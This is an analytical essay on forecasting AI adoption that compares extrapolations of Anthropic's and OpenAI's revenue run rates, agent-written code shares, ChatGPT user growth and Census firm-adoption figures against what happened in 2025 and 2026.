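Anyone who knew in March 2026 how fast agents' pull requests on GitHub were growing could have predicted that agents' share would rise a lot by September, but not by how much, because the share also depended on the total number of pull requests.

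In March 2025, outsiders had no basis for predicting Anthropic's crossing, because the company had not published a series and its share was so low that even insiders had little growth to measure. Amodei knew what his company was about to release, but his forecast was still about ten months too early for merged code. Within eight months of the missed deadline in September 2025, Anthropic passed 80% and Google reached 75%, so a reader who took the miss as proof that such shares were years away would have made a larger error than Amodei did.

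Amodei's forecast that AI might write essentially all code is harder to judge, because nobody has defined "essentially all". If it means 99% of merged lines, the odds have to double 3.5 times after the share reaches 90%. At Anthropic's average pace of one doubling every two months, the share would reach 99% around March 2027, a year later than he suggested. This assumes that engineers don't keep a few percent of the work for themselves. Automatically generated code is also counted as not written by Claude, so if it makes up more than 1% of merged lines, Claude's measured share will never reach 99%.

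## How forecasts of users, firms and revenue turned out

In 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than the company had forecast, while ChatGPT gained users more slowly than OpenAI had planned. Forecasters had good reason to expect AI revenue growth to slow that year, because adoption has limits, unlike time horizons. A service with five billion users can't double in a world of eight billion people, and customers can't spend more than their budgets allow.

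### When one exponential overtakes another

A forecaster may want to know when one growing quantity will pass another, rather than when it will reach a fixed level. Suppose the leader is at $A$ and grows at a rate $a$, while the follower is at $B$ and grows at a faster rate $b$. They are equal when $A e^{at} = B e^{bt}$, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(A/B)}{b-a}$$

The rates here are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so ninefold growth in a year is a rate of 2.20.

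AI companies usually publish a run rate, often one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The run rate can be far above the revenue a company books over a year. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was roughly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*.

OpenAI's run rate rose from $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion at the start of 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. OpenAI's exponential growth rate was ln(20/6), or 1.20 per year, and Anthropic's was ln 9, or 2.20. The logarithm of OpenAI's lead at the end of 2025 was ln(20/9), or 0.80. Dividing this by the difference in growth rates, 0.99, gives 0.8 years. If both rates had held, Anthropic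 would have caught up with OpenAI in October 2026, at about $53 billion.

The crossing date is sensitive because it depends on the difference between two uncertain growth rates. If Anthropic grew sevenfold a year instead of ninefold, the crossing would move to late January 2027. Rounding also affects the date. The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge* gives OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 as $21.4 billion, and using that figure instead of $20 billion delays the crossing by seven weeks.

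### The crossing came early

In early 2026, Epoch AI forecast when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's. It fitted an exponential to each company's annualized revenue, starting when that revenue first passed $1 billion, and found growth of 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The fitted curves crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The interval accounted only for noise in the data, and Epoch AI called extrapolation an aggressive way to forecast revenue because growth this fast often slows as companies get larger.

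Anthropic's revenue growth already seemed to be slowing. A curve with a break in July 2025, after which revenue grew sevenfold a year, fitted the data better by a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1. On that trend, the crossing moved to December. The companies' own plans implied an even later crossing, in May 2027 by the same formula, because OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2-fold in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold at most.

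Anthropic's revenue run rate actually passed OpenAI's around the start of April 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March. Anthropic's share had more than tripled since December to at least $27 billion, which leaves at most about $28 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic passed $30 billion in April, according to GAI Insights' *Wow. Anthropic Now Expected To Have MORE Revenue Than OpenAI This Year*.

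| Forecast | Predicted crossing | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, full trend | August 2026 | 4 months too late |
| 2025 growth repeated | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months too late |
| Epoch AI, Anthropic's recent trend | December 2026 | 8 months too late |
| The companies' growth plans | May 2027 | 13 months too late |

Amodei's revenue forecast was also too cautious. According to *Fortune* (2026), he told one of its journalists in December 2025 that it was perhaps most likely that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. His earlier forecast that AI would write 90% of code was too bold.

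Nearly all of the error came from Anthropic. The next table extends each company's 2025 growth into 2026 and compares it with its reported run rates, in billions of dollars. Where a source gives only the month, the table uses the trend value for mid-month.

| Company | Date in 2026 | 2025 trend | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of February | 24 | Over 25 |
| OpenAI | Mid-August | 42 | Over 40 |
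| OpenAI | September | 47 | Almost 50 |
| Anthropic | May | 21 | 47 |
| Anthropic | End of July | 32 | 65 |
| Anthropic | End of September | 47 | 71 |
| Anthropic | End of October | 56 | 81 |

An exponential drawn through two rounded numbers predicted OpenAI's run rate to within about 6% for nine months. The same method predicted less than half of Anthropic's actual run rate in May. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. They compare this with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year before its growth slowed to threefold a year.

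Anthropic's own forecasts missed by even more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that the company expected a revenue run rate of up to about $26 billion in 2026, and it passed that level before the end of March. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reported a later forecast of as much as $18 billion in sales for the year, but the company booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months.

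### Two ways to count a sale

How Anthropic's revenue compares with OpenAI's depends on how each company counts sales made through cloud providers such as Amazon. If a customer pays $100 through a partner, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the partner's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

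In late September 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was near $70 billion, but in October the company told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

At the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly equal revenue measured by what customers pay, at just under $70 billion and $71 billion respectively. Anthropic was well ahead in the revenue left after partners take their share. Reuters calculated that Anthropic earned half of its 2025 revenue through partners and pays them about 16% of what it earns through them. If those proportions still hold, partners take about 8% of Anthropic's total revenue, leaving about $65 billion, compared with $50 billion for OpenAI.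 OpenAI's restatement implies that its partners take nearly 30% of what its customers pay.

Anthropic first took the lead at about the same time under either measure of revenue. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, an annual rate of $27 billion. Raising that by 40%, as in the September restatement, gives about $38 billion, still below the $47 billion Anthropic had reached in May. The later comparison does depend on the measure. Measured by what customers paid, OpenAI had almost drawn level again by September, whereas two exponentials with fixed growth rates can cross only once.

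Anthropic's run rates can be checked against the prospectus for its share sale (known as an S-1). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third. Multiplying by four gives $46 billion and $68 billion a year, close to the run rates of $47 billion in May and $65 billion to $71 billion between July and September. The run rates, most of which came from unnamed sources or the company itself, were therefore about right. According to the filing, Claude also wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline.

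### Signs of a limit

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Its ninefold growth in 2025 was equivalent to 73% a quarter, so growth in the third quarter was slower than in both the second quarter and the average quarter of 2025.

Saturation is only one possible reason for the weak quarter. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it mainly to competition, because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He expected growth to recover after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The first figures support him. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that run-rate revenue rose 14% in October, after rising only about 9% in August and September combined.

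One month of growth is weak evidence of a trend. Mowshowitz quotes a man who had bet that Anthropic's run rate would not grow tenfold in 2026. The man had assumed he would lose the money, but after the third quarter he gave himself perhaps a 30% chance of winning. He loses if the run rate reaches $90 billion by the end of December. It would reach $105 billion at October's pace and about $88 billion at the pace of August and September, so the bet depends on which of these two short periods is more typical.

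Large customers are the clearest example of a finite supply. The number of customers that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 1,500 in December and 11,900 in September 2026, doubling about every three months in 2026. These customers already include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, so the number from the Fortune 500 can't double again.

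Existing customers can still spend more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue had grown about 13-fold over twelve months. If the two figures cover the same periods, about 70% of the latest revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier. The only obvious limit on a firm's spending is its whole budget, but spending also depends on price. OpenAI has cut prices on some models, and one fund manager told Business Standard that further cuts could make revenue grow more slowly than use.

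Adding OpenAI's and Anthropic's run rates together removes the effect of customers who switched between them. By You and Bye's count, the combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly pace of 7.5-fold up to August 2026. Some of this acceleration occurred because the faster-growing company had become a larger part of the total. On the rounded figures used above, the combined growth factor would have risen from 4.1 to 5.1 even if both companies had only repeated their 2025 growth. The rest reflects Anthropic's surge. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, then took about four months to double again.

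You and Bye also calculate an upper limit on how long the growth could last. If the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, though they don't consider that a reasonable forecast. In their view, whether growth slows long before then depends on whether each improvement in the models opens a new market or only helps to fill the existing one.

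### First adoption and depth of use

Marketing researchers have long separated the spread of a product from how much each buyer uses it. The best-known model of the first, which Frank Bass published in 1969, describes the share $F$ of eventual adopters who have already adopted:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = (p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here $p$ is the rate at which people adopt on their own, and $q$ measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. When $p$ is zero, this is the logistic curve.

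Both models count each adopter once, so a company where one employee tries a chatbot counts as much as one where every engineer runs agents all day. Revenue is the number of adopters multiplied by their average spending, so it can keep growing after adoption has slowed. If the share of firms using AI rises from 18% to 22% while each firm's spending triples, revenue grows 3.7-fold.

Growth in ChatGPT's users followed the slowing part of such a curve. OpenAI wanted one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and reached that target about seven months late. The target had looked reasonable because OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million in early October. An exponential through those figures reaches a billion just before Christmas. A straight line reaches it in late January 2026, so this is a rare case in which even linear extrapolation was too optimistic.

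OpenAI's revenue growth did not slow in the same way. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports that annualised revenue had roughly doubled since the end of 2025, helped by demand for coding agents, subscriptions and a new advertising business. Weekly users had grown by only about a quarter since October. The count of a billion weekly users covers all of OpenAI's products, so ChatGPT alone may have passed a billion somewhat later.

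### What counts as a firm that uses AI

Figures for firms vary as widely as those for code. GAI Insights reports that among businesses that use the payments company Ramp, the share paying for Anthropic's products rose from one in 25 to one in five in a year. The odds that one of these businesses pays for Anthropic's products therefore grew sixfold. However, this share also rises when a firm switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, which doesn't increase the number of firms that use AI. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses.

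The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, and its figures have risen much more slowly. About 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. The survey gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a corporation with 50,000, so heavy spending by large companies barely affects the figures.

The bureau had recently changed its question. It used to ask whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and just under 10% of firms said yes in the late summer of 2025. The new question covers any business function, including marketing and administration. The share rose to about 18% within a few months, mostly because of the new wording.

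A forecaster who overlooked the change in the question would expect half of all firms to use AI by autumn 2027. That date comes from fitting a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the figures of 10% in August 2025 and 22% in July 2026, which implies that the odds of a firm using AI double about every eight months. Fitting the same curve to the two results from the new question gives a doubling time of 22 months, and the share reaches 50% in late 2029. That date is also rough, since rounding alone could move it to anywhere from early 2029 to early 2031, and some firms may never have a use for AI.
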